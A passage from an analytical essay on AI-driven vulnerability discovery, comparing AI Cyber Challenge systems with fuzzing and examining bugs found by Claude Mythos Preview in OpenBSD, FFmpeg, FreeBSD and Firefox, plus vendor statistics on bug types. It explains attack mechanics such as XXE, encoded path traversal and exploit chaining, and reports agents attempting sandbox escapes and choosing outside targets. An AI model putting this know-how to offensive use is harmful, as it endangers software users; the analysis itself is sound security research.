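| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. Combined with DARPA's total of 54, the table implies that the fuzzer found two bugs that all seven AI systems missed.

The C figures make fuzzing look better than it would on a harder set of bugs. Of the 40 C bugs, 21 are in Wireshark, Shadowsocks (a proxy program) and systemd (a Linux service manager). The organisers' notes indicate that they meant these bugs to test patching and the sorting of duplicates, so they made most of the bugs easy to trigger.

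The Java figures, by contrast, may overstate what AI contributed. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why the fuzzer did so badly. Java programs often expect inputs with a strict structure, such as XML. Many of the planted Java bugs make the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers are poorly suited to finding such bugs. The example inputs that OSS-Fuzz supplies for Java are of lower quality. Better examples might have let the fuzzer find more of these bugs without AI. Five of the seven teams had collected their own examples before the final, so those examples, rather than AI, may explain how teams found some of the 14 Java bugs that the fuzzer missed.

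Of the 22 bugs that only the AI systems found, 15 were in challenges that came with a code change. A language model can use the change to work out what might have gone wrong, but an ordinary fuzzer can't. This fits the results from BugStone, where models also did far better with a hint. Two teams, Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug, also used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen parts of the code. In the challenges with a code change, they found no bugs that teams without directed fuzzing had missed.

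### Ways around an obstacle

In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, the obstacle was the input format. A PDF can contain a form in an XML format called XFA. XML lets a document refer to outside content, and a carelessly configured parser will fetch that content, which can let an attacker read private files. Programmers have known about this weakness, called XML external entity injection, for many years. To trigger one planted example, a system had to produce a working PDF with a working XFA form inside it. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will nearly always break the PDF or the form before it triggers the bug. The AI systems could learn the format from the source code and write a short script to build a valid file.

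Another planted bug, in the archive library Commons Compress, depended on URL encoding. Archives store a name for each file, and `../` in a file name means "go up one folder". A library that follows such a name without checking it may write outside the folder the user chose, a flaw called path traversal. Zhang and colleagues describe the correct fix as decoding the name before normalising it, so the faulty code evidently did these steps in the wrong order. An attacker could then write `../` as `%2e%2e%2f`, and the `../` would appear only after the check. A fuzzer gets little feedback that `%2e%2` is nearly right, but a model trained on many examples of URL encoding can write the whole string.

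Triggering one of the curl bugs required a message in a strict format, with each field beginning with its type and length. The program then reached the faulty code indirectly, through a function pointer, which is a variable that holds the address of the function to run. The line that makes such a call doesn't name the function, so a tool that follows calls through the source code can easily miss which function runs. The AI systems worked out where the call led and built a suitable message. Judging by Stenberg's list, the bug was probably one of the three NULL pointers.

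Some systems also recognised repeated mistakes. In Shadowsocks, the organisers had planted five overflows in one parsing function, all caused by the same mistake. Three systems patched overflows there that they had never triggered, and some of them did so by recognising the pattern and fixing every copy. As with BugStone, these were variants of a mistake the system had already seen.

### The bugs that got away

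The two C bugs that neither the fuzzer nor any AI system found were both in curl. To reach one, an input had to get through a series of bit-level scrambling operations. The other was behind AES encryption and Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Zhang and colleagues think the models made small errors at each step, which accumulated. They suggest letting a model check its work with a tool as it goes.

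Both of these bugs also appear to be among Stenberg's NULL pointers, which are about as ordinary as C bugs get. If so, seven well-funded systems failed to find a type of mistake that any C programmer would recognise, because the organisers had hidden the path to it. Finding a very hard bug would not be evidence that a system had discovered a new kind, since bugs of a familiar kind can also be very hard to find.

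The Java examples come from a single PDFBox harness with six planted bugs. Four made the program hang and two made it run out of memory. A hang gives little information about its cause, so the systems' duplicate filters tended to treat several different hangs as one bug. Once a fuzzer had found an easy hang, it kept triggering that hang and never reached the code beyond it. A person would probably patch the first hang temporarily and continue, but none of the seven systems tried this.

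Some failures are evidence about how carefully the teams assembled their systems rather than what language models can recognise. A bug in the video decoder dav1d was a signed integer overflow, where a calculation produces a number too large for its type. AddressSanitizer does not report these overflows. Several teams had included the sanitizer that does, but only Trail of Bits' system handled the bug correctly. A bug in systemd caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs, whereas the organisers ran each input 100 times.

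### How much credit the models deserve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage over plain fuzzing largely to language models. Their best evidence is that the bug-finding systems from Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus language models, each found several bugs that the plain fuzzer missed. The individual cases also support this explanation, since models are good at reading a format from source code and writing a script to match it, which fuzzers don't do.

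But nobody reran the finalists' systems with the models switched off, which would be the most direct way to measure what the models added. The fuzzer had only six hours per harness and a single configuration, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a longer run, a different fuzzer or the teams' private example inputs might have found more. Its result is also being compared with a combined total of 54 from seven systems, which Carney reports spent $359,000 between them. The comparison favored the fuzzer in other ways, because the researchers had already picked out the harnesses that mattered and the fuzzer didn't have to handle dozens of challenges at once.

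The result for 42-b3yond-6ug also weakens the case for giving autonomous agents most of the credit. The team relied on conventional fuzzing and program analysis to find bugs, and used language models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It earned 70.1 points for finding vulnerabilities, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6 and well ahead of the 54.3 earned by Theori, whose system gave its agents the most freedom. Theori's technical trouble makes the comparison unfair, but 42-b3yond-6ug's score suggests that a system with solid fuzzing can do well at finding bugs with only modest use of language models.

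I think the models made it possible to reach bugs of known types behind formats, encodings and calls that the fuzzer couldn't get past.

For the planted bugs, however, the contest's design partly guaranteed this conclusion. The organisers chose the bug types in advance, so any advantage over the fuzzer had to come from being better at finding bugs of known types, even if the systems could also have found new ones. Only the real bugs could have included a new type, and the published evidence gives totals for those without listing their types. The fuzzing test covered only the planted bugs, so it also can't show how many of the 25 real ones a plain fuzzer would have found. The fact that the real bugs survived earlier fuzzing doesn't reliably show that a plain fuzzer would have missed them, because the organisers had added some of the projects to OSS-Fuzz specially for the contest.

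The finalists also depended on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A stronger model might well get through the encryption that protected curl's last NULL pointer bug, but that is a known kind of bug.

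## What kinds of bugs have the frontier models of 2026 found?

The strongest models of 2026 can search a program for bugs without starting from an earlier bug or a recent code change. They have found flaws that people and fuzzers had overlooked for up to 27 years. However, the best-documented of these come from familiar kinds of mistakes, such as missing length checks and pointers to freed memory. A few depend on a combination of several ordinary mistakes or features, which makes them the best candidates for something more than new instances of known kinds.

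### Auditing without a starting bug

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it gave only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how the company's researchers used it to audit open-source software:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet access.
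2. The model ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5.
3. The researchers start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest ranked. The prompt is one paragraph that essentially asks the agent to find a security vulnerability.
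4. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a possible flaw and runs the program to test it. It can add debugging code or use a debugger, and it repeats this step as often as it needs to.
5. The agent either reports that it found no bug or submits a report with a proof of vulnerability.
6. Another agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes valid bugs that would affect hardly anyone.

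Most hypotheses in this kind of search probably fail. For example, an agent might suspect that a picture title can overflow its buffer, trace the title back to where the program reads it, and find a length check that prevents the overflow. It would then try another hypothesis.

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, built a similar system after Anthropic sent it a first batch of bugs in February 2026. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla gives each agent a target file, tells it in effect that "there is a bug in this part of the code", and asks it to build a test case for the bug. Staff choose the targets using their own judgement and automated signals. Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk code in earlier years, but those models only read the code and raised too many false alarms. The newer agents could run tests to discard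 bad guesses.

An open-ended search can still rely heavily on precedent. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of how Claude Opus 4.6, the model it used before Mythos Preview, finds bugs. Anthropic says the model looks at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody addressed, spots patterns that tend to cause problems, or understands a piece of logic well enough to know what input would break it. The first two approaches lead mostly to known kinds of bug, and only the third has an obvious route to an unfamiliar kind.

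Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on that blog, objected that the results were "just instances in existing classes" and that a language model could go no further until people had done the reasoning first. The published bugs fit his description, but he offered no test of the limit he described.

### How much people still do

Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems on a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. An A0 system contributes nothing, an A1 system advises a person who does the work, and an A2 system carries out steps that a person specifies. An A3 system plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck. An A4 system needs no help once it has a target, and an A5 system also chooses its own targets.

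A second scale measures how often the results hold up. At C1, most do. At C2, they hold up as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert rate. C3 requires the same rate as C2, but on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

In early 2024 language models mostly worked at A2, where people designed the pipeline and the model wrote a fuzzing harness or drafted a fix. The first A3 agents, including Big Sleep, found real zero-days later that year. Lbath and colleagues date A4 discovery to around June 2025. By then, companies on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne had judged 72% of 886 closed reports from an agent called XBOW to be genuine. Unattended bug-finding therefore predates the frontier models of 2026. Mythos Preview was the first to reach C3, in May 2026.

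That rating depends largely on reviewers having confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 Mythos Preview findings, or 90.6%. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, explains that the sample included only bugs the model had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic checked a small number itself. The reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the bugs were high or critical, so 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated.

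Some outsiders doubt that the 90.6% figure is representative of all the findings. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project, and the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks readers to trust it without releasing the details. A duplicate can still be a real bug, so these counts don't contradict the 90.6%. But somebody else had already reported it, so it isn't even a new bug of a known kind.

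Neither scale measures novelty. An agent could get the top rating on both by finding nothing but forgotten length checks.

Lbath and colleagues also give results for other companies. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI chose outside systems to attack and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in them, which the review rates A5 and C1. Google's CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. In April 2026, Google's Chrome browser project confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent that used Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download. These results show that the ability to find vulnerabilities isn't limited to one company, but they also don't identify the mistakes behind the bugs. Individual bugs are more informative about those mistakes.

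### A gap in OpenBSD's arithmetic

The oldest bug that Carlini and colleagues describe had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD had been audited for years, and Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research that found its vulnerabilities becoming rarer after those audits.

TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge them. In 1998 OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement, or SACK, which lets the receiver report separate ranges of bytes that have arrived, so the sender need only resend the missing ones. OpenBSD tracks the missing ranges, called holes, in a linked list, where each entry points to the next.

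The code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, which was usually harmless. There was a second mistake. If one acknowledgement deleted the only hole in the list and also called for a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to the deleted entry. The pointer was NULL, so this crashed the whole machine.

To trigger the second mistake, a range had to start at or before the beginning of the hole and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far. A range could pass both checks, though they seemed contradictory, because TCP's byte numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, as a clock returns to 1 after 12, and the code effectively compared two numbers by taking the shorter way round.

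Suppose the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 3 o'clock. A range starting at 8 o'clock counts as before 1, because 8 to 1 is five hours forward. It also counts as after 3, because 3 to 8 is five hours forward. The comparison works for numbers that are close together, but the code didn't check the start of the range, so it allowed numbers that were far apart.

The missing range check, the integer overflow in the comparison and the write through a NULL pointer are all well-documented weaknesses. The bug is subtle because the first two made the third reachable. Anthropic's researchers found it during a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

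### A marker value in FFmpeg

The video library FFmpeg contained a simpler mistake in its code for the common H.264 format. A frame of H.264 video consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The table stores slice numbers in 16 bits, which can't hold a number above 65,535, but FFmpeg counts the slices in 32 bits and sets no upper limit.

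Before decoding a frame, FFmpeg fills the table with −1, which is stored as 65,535 in this format and marks a position as belonging to no slice. If a frame has enough slices, one of them is also numbered 65,535. The decoder can then treat a position outside the picture as part of that slice and write outside its memory.

Big Sleep's two SQLite bugs also came from a misused marker value and a 16-bit limit. The FFmpeg bug combines these two problems, but it is still another new instance of a known kind of bug.

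The use of −1 dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg with millions of generated files, but they were unlikely to produce a frame with tens of thousands of slices, since real videos have only a handful per frame. The weakness is of a known kind, but Carlini and colleagues take the bug as evidence of a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier methods. That may be true of the search, since the model could reason about a limit that ordinary videos never approach. They consider the bug hard to exploit.

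### Two forgotten lengths

FreeBSD, another operating system, had a 17-year-old bug that was almost identical to the overflow in the 64-character name field. Its file-sharing service copied data from a network packet into a space on the stack with only 96 bytes left. The code checked the data's length but allowed up to 400 bytes. A stranger on the internet could take complete control of an affected server. Mythos Preview's exploit used return-oriented programming, a technique that dates from 2007.

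The security company AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported the same kind of mistake in the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL rated the bug high severity and described it in its January 2026 security advisory as CVE-2025-15467. Some encrypted messages include an initialisation vector, a value that helps make each encryption different. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking that it would fit. The bug affected version 3.0, released in 2021, and later versions, so it was much younger than the others.

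Both bugs are stack-based buffer overflows, the weakness that Aleph One's tutorial explained in 1996. They were in software that specialists examine closely, which suggests that heavy scrutiny doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked every length. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about FreeBSD. A model can read essentially every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

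### A moved table in Firefox

Mozilla has published short descriptions of 12 Firefox bugs that its agents found with Mythos Preview and other models. One was a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for converting XML documents into other forms.

XSLT's `key()` function looks up parts of a document, and Firefox stored the results in a hash table. When a hash table fills up, the program typically moves its contents to a larger area of memory and frees the old one. In this bug, one call to `key()` could trigger another before the first had finished. The second call could make the table move, leaving the first with a pointer to freed memory.

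This is a use-after-free, one of the best-known memory errors in browsers. C++ programmers also know the hazard of keeping a pointer into a table that might move. The nested call made the hazard easier to miss, because the line that moved the table was outside the code that held the pointer. The bug was one of several serious XSLT flaws that Mozilla fixed at the time.

### A wallpaper and a certificate

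The bugs described so far all involve a program misusing its own memory. Carlini and colleagues also report finding many logic bugs, where the code runs without an obvious error but doesn't enforce the rules it should. Some let a person log in without a password, and others let a stranger become an administrator. Anthropic withheld the details in April 2026 because nobody had patched these bugs yet.

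One of Mozilla's 12 bugs is a patched flaw of this sort. Firefox displays websites in restricted content processes, so that an attacker who takes over one can't control the whole browser. A separate parent process has more privileges. Mozilla found that a compromised content process could send any image to the parent process as a wallpaper, and the parent would decode it.

The flaw let a less trusted process choose image data that a more trusted one would decode. A crash detector would not flag this, because decoding an image is not an error. An attacker would still need a second bug, in an image decoder, to escape the restrictions on the less trusted process. Mozilla says that finding the flaw required reasoning about how far to trust each input, which is difficult to automate. Still, failing to guard the boundary between trusted and untrusted code is a long-documented type of mistake.

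Anthropic also describes an authentication flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could forge a certificate, the digital document that proves a website's identity, and run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The flaw, CVE-2026-5194, is now patched. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic described the bug's effect and promised a technical analysis later. Very different coding mistakes can allow a forged certificate, so the effect alone doesn't show how novel the flaw was.

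| Bug | Age | Weakness | Degree of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD SACK | 27 years | Missing range check, integer overflow and NULL pointer write | New combination at most |
| FFmpeg H.264 | 16 years | Marker value confused with a real number, leading to an out-of-bounds write | New instance |
| FreeBSD file sharing | 17 years | Stack-based buffer overflow | New instance |
| OpenSSL messages | About 4 years | Stack-based buffer overflow | New instance |
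| Firefox XSLT | 20 years | Use-after-free | New instance |
| Firefox wallpaper | Not published | Too much trust in data from another process | New instance |

These bugs are a tiny and unrepresentative share of what the models have found. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their account, more than 99% of Mythos Preview's findings were still unpatched. They say they focused on memory errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them and their team knows them well. Mozilla calls its selection of bugs "somewhat arbitrary".

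### Why old bugs stayed hidden

A bug can survive for decades for reasons unrelated to its type. The FFmpeg bug requires a frame with 65,536 slices, which ordinary users never encounter. Another of Mozilla's bugs involved a web table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit field. Fuzzers had missed it for years, even though the test case was extremely small.

Public records suggest that old bugs are now being found much faster. Lbath and colleagues looked at bugs that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these bugs per month as in 2025. Most of the increase followed the overall rise in reported vulnerabilities. Among records with a known bug age, the share of old bugs rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most Linux kernel bugs but for only 2% to 3% of other records,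 and few records list the tool that found the bug. The increase could come from AI systems searching old code, but it could also have other causes.

A bug's age is not evidence against its being a new kind either. Programs contained format-string bugs for years before anyone recognised them as a class. An old bug could be the first known example of a new kind, and finding out requires looking at the mistake itself. In the cases above, the mistake is familiar once someone points it out.

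### When several bugs meet

The OpenBSD bug may count as a new combination of mistakes, but only a weak one unless the same mistakes could plausibly occur together in other programs. A related bug elsewhere is conceivable, since other systems also have to compare TCP sequence numbers, which wrap around. But this bug requires a list with exactly one hole, which makes it look rather specific to OpenBSD.

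A different Firefox bug is a stronger candidate for a new kind of bug. Firefox's JavaScript engine stores numbers and pointers in the same 64-bit format and uses some of the spare patterns for "not a number", or NaN, to mark pointers. Mozilla found that one process could send another a raw NaN whose pattern looked like a pointer, and the receiving process would treat it as a real object. The bug combines the engine's way of storing values with a failure to check data from another process. Any browser that stores values in a similar way could have the same problem. However, treating one type of data as another is a documented weakness called type confusion, and Mozilla doesn't present the bug as the first of its kind.

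Some bugs are complicated because they depend on several features interacting, rather than on several flaws. Triggering a 15-year-old bug in Firefox's `<legend>` element, which labels part of a web form, required combining three normal parts of a browser: a limit on nested function calls, properties that a script can add to an object, and the system that clears away unused objects. Finding that combination is impressive, but the underlying weakness is not new, only harder to reach.

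An exploit chain joins several vulnerabilities, each of which would be a flaw by itself. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview joined two, three or four Linux vulnerabilities to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. The model also wrote a browser exploit that joined four vulnerabilities. Linux loads its kernel at a random address, so an attacker who can write to memory often needs another bug to learn where to write. Security researchers have long joined bugs for this reason.

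It is hard to judge how original most of these chains are because Anthropic is withholding the details until the bugs have patches. It has published cryptographic fingerprints of many of its reports so that people can later verify that it had them in April, but the fingerprints don't show whether the ideas were new.

### What Mozilla makes of its bugs

Mozilla's Firefox 148 fixed 22 security bugs found by Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 found by an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The better model was only part of the reason for the increase, because Mozilla had also built and improved its own system for running the agents.

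Mozilla says it hasn't seen any bugs that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. An unsigned summary of the announcement, *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), adds that Mozilla had found no category or complexity of bug that people can find and the model can't. The summary also says Mozilla doubts that future models will find entirely new categories of bugs beyond human understanding.

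Mozilla is saying that elite researchers could have found these bugs, which does not mean that their types are all known. People discovered SQL injection, request smuggling and Spectre, so a model could find a new class that an elite researcher could also have found. But Mozilla's engineers have had to understand and fix hundreds of these bugs, and they had good reason to mention a new class if they had recognised one.

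Mozilla's logs also show agents trying a known attack. In JavaScript, many objects inherit properties from a shared object called a prototype, and an attacker who can alter the prototype can change how the others behave. Human researchers had escaped Firefox's restrictions this way several times, so Mozilla froze the prototypes in the parent process. The agents tried the same attack many times, and the change blocked them. Mozilla doesn't say whether the agents had learned the idea from earlier reports or worked it out from the code.

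### What curl's maintainer makes of his

Daniel Stenberg of curl was much less impressed. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), he stresses that the model found only one vulnerability, which he rated low severity. The model's first scan had reported five, but according to VulnCheck's summary, three of the others were false alarms and the fourth was a bug with no security impact.

In a passage quoted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg said he saw "no evidence" that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, and he called the excitement around it primarily marketing. His sample was small, though, and somebody else ran the scan because he never received the access he had been promised. In a later post, quoted in *The pressure* (2026), he attributed the low number of findings to decades of careful work on curl, but stressed that the program still had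 bugs.

Lbath and colleagues note that Stenberg found most AI reports invalid in 2025, but by October 2026 was describing a large number of high-quality ones, mostly about low and medium-severity problems. In one effort that curl joined, 41 of 45 AI findings were real problems. Stenberg considered them rather trivial and noted that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into. His comments are about how much the bugs matter rather than how new they are, since a rare problem can still be of a common type.

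In autumn 2026, after the Mythos Preview scan of curl in May, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project's next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity. The project had published only two others at that level since 2021. He didn't say who had found the new ones or whether they had used AI, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after the scan. If any were already there in May, the model missed them.

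## Does AI find a different mix of bug types?

Published figures on the types of bug that AI systems find vary widely. The security vendor Securin reported in July 2026 that at least half of the weaknesses behind AI-credited vulnerabilities were memory errors. Another vendor, Palo Alto Networks, classed only 4% of the 14,090 findings from its own system as memory or calculation errors. Both figures could be accurate, because the vendors counted bugs in very different software. AI seems to have made automated tools much better at finding logic flaws such as missing permission checks, but human auditors already knew those flaws well.

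### Two vendors with opposite results

Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 vulnerabilities that public sources credit to AI with all 40,323 CVE records from 2026 up to that point. Verma, who works at Securin, grouped the CWE labels on these records into families. Memory corruption was far more common among the AI finds than in the full list. Injection, the family that includes SQL injection, was far less common. The article gives two sets of percentages for the same comparison:

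| Family of weakness | AI-credited records | All 2026 records |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, in the summary | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption, in the main text | 57.7% | 19.0% |
| Injection, in the summary | 4.2% | 23.0% |
| Injection, in the main text | 3.8% | 20.1% |

Verma doesn't explain the discrepancy. The article also gives the number of AI finds as both 186 and 185, so it may mix two versions of the data. The percentages are shares of CWE labels, and one record can have several labels, so they aren't exactly shares of vulnerabilities. But in both versions, memory corruption is roughly three times as common among the AI finds as in the full list, and injection is about a fifth as common.

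Verma concludes that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are not "humans but faster". The comparison doesn't establish this, because it doesn't adjust for which programs people and AI systems searched.

Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes a much larger set of findings with almost the opposite mix of bug types. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, and the report advertises the company's service for shielding software that has no patch yet. Unit 42's system, NOVA, uses several frontier models and examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Agents read each project's code and history, suggest possible flaws and write a working demonstration of each one. NOVA reruns the demonstration in a clean environment, then drafts a patch and a report. People take part only in the final review.

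Of the 14,090 findings, 557 were memory and calculation issues, which Unit 42 regards as the kind of bug that fuzzers already find well. Resource management and denial-of-service problems bring the total to 1,121, or 8.0%. The other 92% include missing access controls, path traversal and code injection.

Unit 42 says it confirmed all of these findings through its own validation process, but it doesn't report how many the projects' maintainers have accepted.

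### How the choice of programs changes the mix

Most of NOVA's targets were in languages that, like Java, normally prevent the memory overwrites possible in C and C++:

| Language | Projects | Findings | Prominent types, according to Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | Path traversal, server-side request forgery |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | Code injection, prototype pollution, server-side request forgery |
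| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | Access control |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | Memory safety, resource management |
| Java and related languages | 14 | 1,784 | Access control |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and others | 12 | 1,524 | Access control (for Python) |

(Server-side request forgery means tricking a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. Prototype pollution is tampering with JavaScript's shared prototypes, as Mozilla's agents tried to do.)

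The C and C++ projects produced 1,925 findings, only 14% of the total. If all 557 memory and calculation issues came from those projects, they would make up 29% of the findings there. If Unit 42 had scanned only those projects, the same system could have reported a share of these issues up to seven times as high.

Even the upper limit of 29% is well below Verma's 50.1%, so the programming language can't explain the whole gap. NOVA's instructions probably explain some of the rest. They break a broad audit into specific questions, such as whether a user's data can reach a file operation, an outgoing network request, a database query or a command. Those questions direct the search towards path traversal, request forgery and injection, even in a C program. Unit 42 also used its own bug categories, so it may have counted some crashes as denial of service that Verma would count as memory corruption.

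A single developer's results can also differ greatly from Verma's sample. *HoF-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark built from 95 published vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE attributes to its AI systems. The vulnerabilities come from four C projects, including OpenSSL and curl, and four web applications in PHP or JavaScript. The most common type is cross-site scripting, which plants an attacker's script in a page that other people view, with nine cases. SQL injection and incorrect authorisation have eight cases each, and NULL pointer errors have six.

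Cross-site scripting and SQL injection alone make up 18% of the benchmark, whereas Verma found about 4% for the whole injection family. The benchmark's builders selected projects with at least five AISLE findings and left out cases they couldn't reproduce in a common version of the code, so the 18% isn't AISLE's overall rate either. But it is evidence against the idea that AI systems rarely find injection flaws.

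The same effect appears in vulnerabilities from before the newest models. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the public records of 13 large US firms that received early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Before the April 2026 launch, memory-safety flaws made up 33.0% of these firms' vulnerabilities, compared with 15.5% at other firms outside China. Mosk attributes the difference largely to the firms' products. The Glasswing firms make operating systems, browsers and network software, much of it in languages like C. A third of the comparison group's vulnerabilities came from three organisations that specialise in small web applications and plugins for WordPress, a program for building websites. Most flaws in this kind of software are injection flaws.

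Memory corruption makes up 18% to 19% of Verma's full list, close to its share in that second group. An AI system that searched only operating systems and browsers could easily exceed that share while finding the same mix of bugs that people find there. An increase from 33% to 50% or more would need another explanation, and a likely one is the preference for bugs that a sanitizer can confirm, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledged.

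### Which findings enter the statistics

Verma's sample is also small compared with other counts of AI discoveries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in its report on the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues count 2,290 CVE records from the first ten months of 2026 that name an AI system as the finder. The counts cover different periods, but Securin and VulnCheck published at about the same time, and VulnCheck's total is almost six times Securin's. That difference must come mostly from what each company accepted as evidence of AI involvement.

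Public records often don't show whether AI helped find a bug. Only 43% of the 2026 CVE records name any finder, and a person who used a model may list only their own name. Mosk also searched vendors' advisories and other acknowledgements, and compiled a database of 41,299 credited finders, 14 of which are AI systems. Lbath and colleagues find that the records naming an AI system come from a few dozen organisations each quarter, so the mix of bug types attributed to AI may largely reflect which targets those organisations chose.

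Many findings also never receive a CVE record. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, of which VulnCheck could match only 126 to published records. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security explained that people still have to review and coordinate findings before publication. He expected the organisations that issue CVE records to prioritise findings more strictly. If they favour severe flaws or flaws with a convincing demonstration, memory errors could receive records sooner than subtle permission problems. Nobody has published the types of all the Glasswing findings, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

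Unit 42 avoids the problem by counting its findings directly, but it may have counted some flaws more than once. Its report describes 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, and 4,141 cases where an application could reach one of those flaws through its own code. It is unclear whether the count of 14,090 includes those cases. If it does, NOVA counted many package flaws several times, which would inflate the share of bug types common in small packages.

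Errors in labelling bugs add more uncertainty. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the forum that models are better at detecting vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry for it. They often recognise the general family but pick the wrong specific type. Okeke acknowledged that the official labels used to grade the models' answers may also contain errors. These problems should affect comparisons between broad families, such as Verma's, less than comparisons between narrow entries.

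### What happened to the same firms' software

A fairer test would keep the software fixed and compare the bugs found before and after a better model arrived. Mosk's study comes closest. It follows the Glasswing firms from October 2025 to September 2026 and compares them with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. The figures below convert Mosk's estimates into approximate percentage rises relative to the Chinese firms:

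| Type of vulnerability | Monthly average per Glasswing firm before launch | Estimated rise after launch |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 120% |
| Memory-safety flaws | 8.4 | 90% |
| Other known types | 20.0 | 115% |
| Flaws that an automatic test can confirm | 12.9 | 130% |
| Flaws that need an understanding of the program's purpose | 15.5 | 105% |

The categories overlap. Flaws that an automatic test can confirm include memory-safety flaws, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The last row covers problems such as missing authorisation, broken authentication and weak cryptography.

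Memory errors did not increase much faster than other bug types, as they should have if the model had mainly found memory errors. But the estimates are imprecise. The one for memory-safety flaws is compatible with anything from a rise of about 20% to a near tripling, so the differences between the rows could easily be chance, and a moderate change in the mix would be hard to see.

The study also counts every bug the firms disclosed, whoever found it. Bugs found by a firm's own staff rose eightfold, from about 4 to 32 a month, but this accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. Some outsiders presumably used other models, but this rarely appears in the records. Mosk's results are therefore fairly good evidence that all the main types increased together at these firms, but weaker evidence about what Mythos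 Preview found.

The wider public record looks similar. Lbath and colleagues count 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 from the same months of 2026, and every class of vulnerability increased. They chart the classes but don't give a figure for each, so some may have grown faster than others.

Even a clear shift in that chart would be hard to attribute to AI. Two thirds of the increase came from six organisations that issue CVE records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. According to the appendix, the third-party group includes the issuers covering WordPress plugins. Plugin flaws are mostly injection flaws, so slower growth in that group could lower injection's share of the total even if nobody had changed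 how they look for bugs.

Records that name an AI system made up 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026. Lbath and colleagues treat this as a lower bound and do not determine how much of the overall rise is due to AI.

### Flaws that don't crash anything

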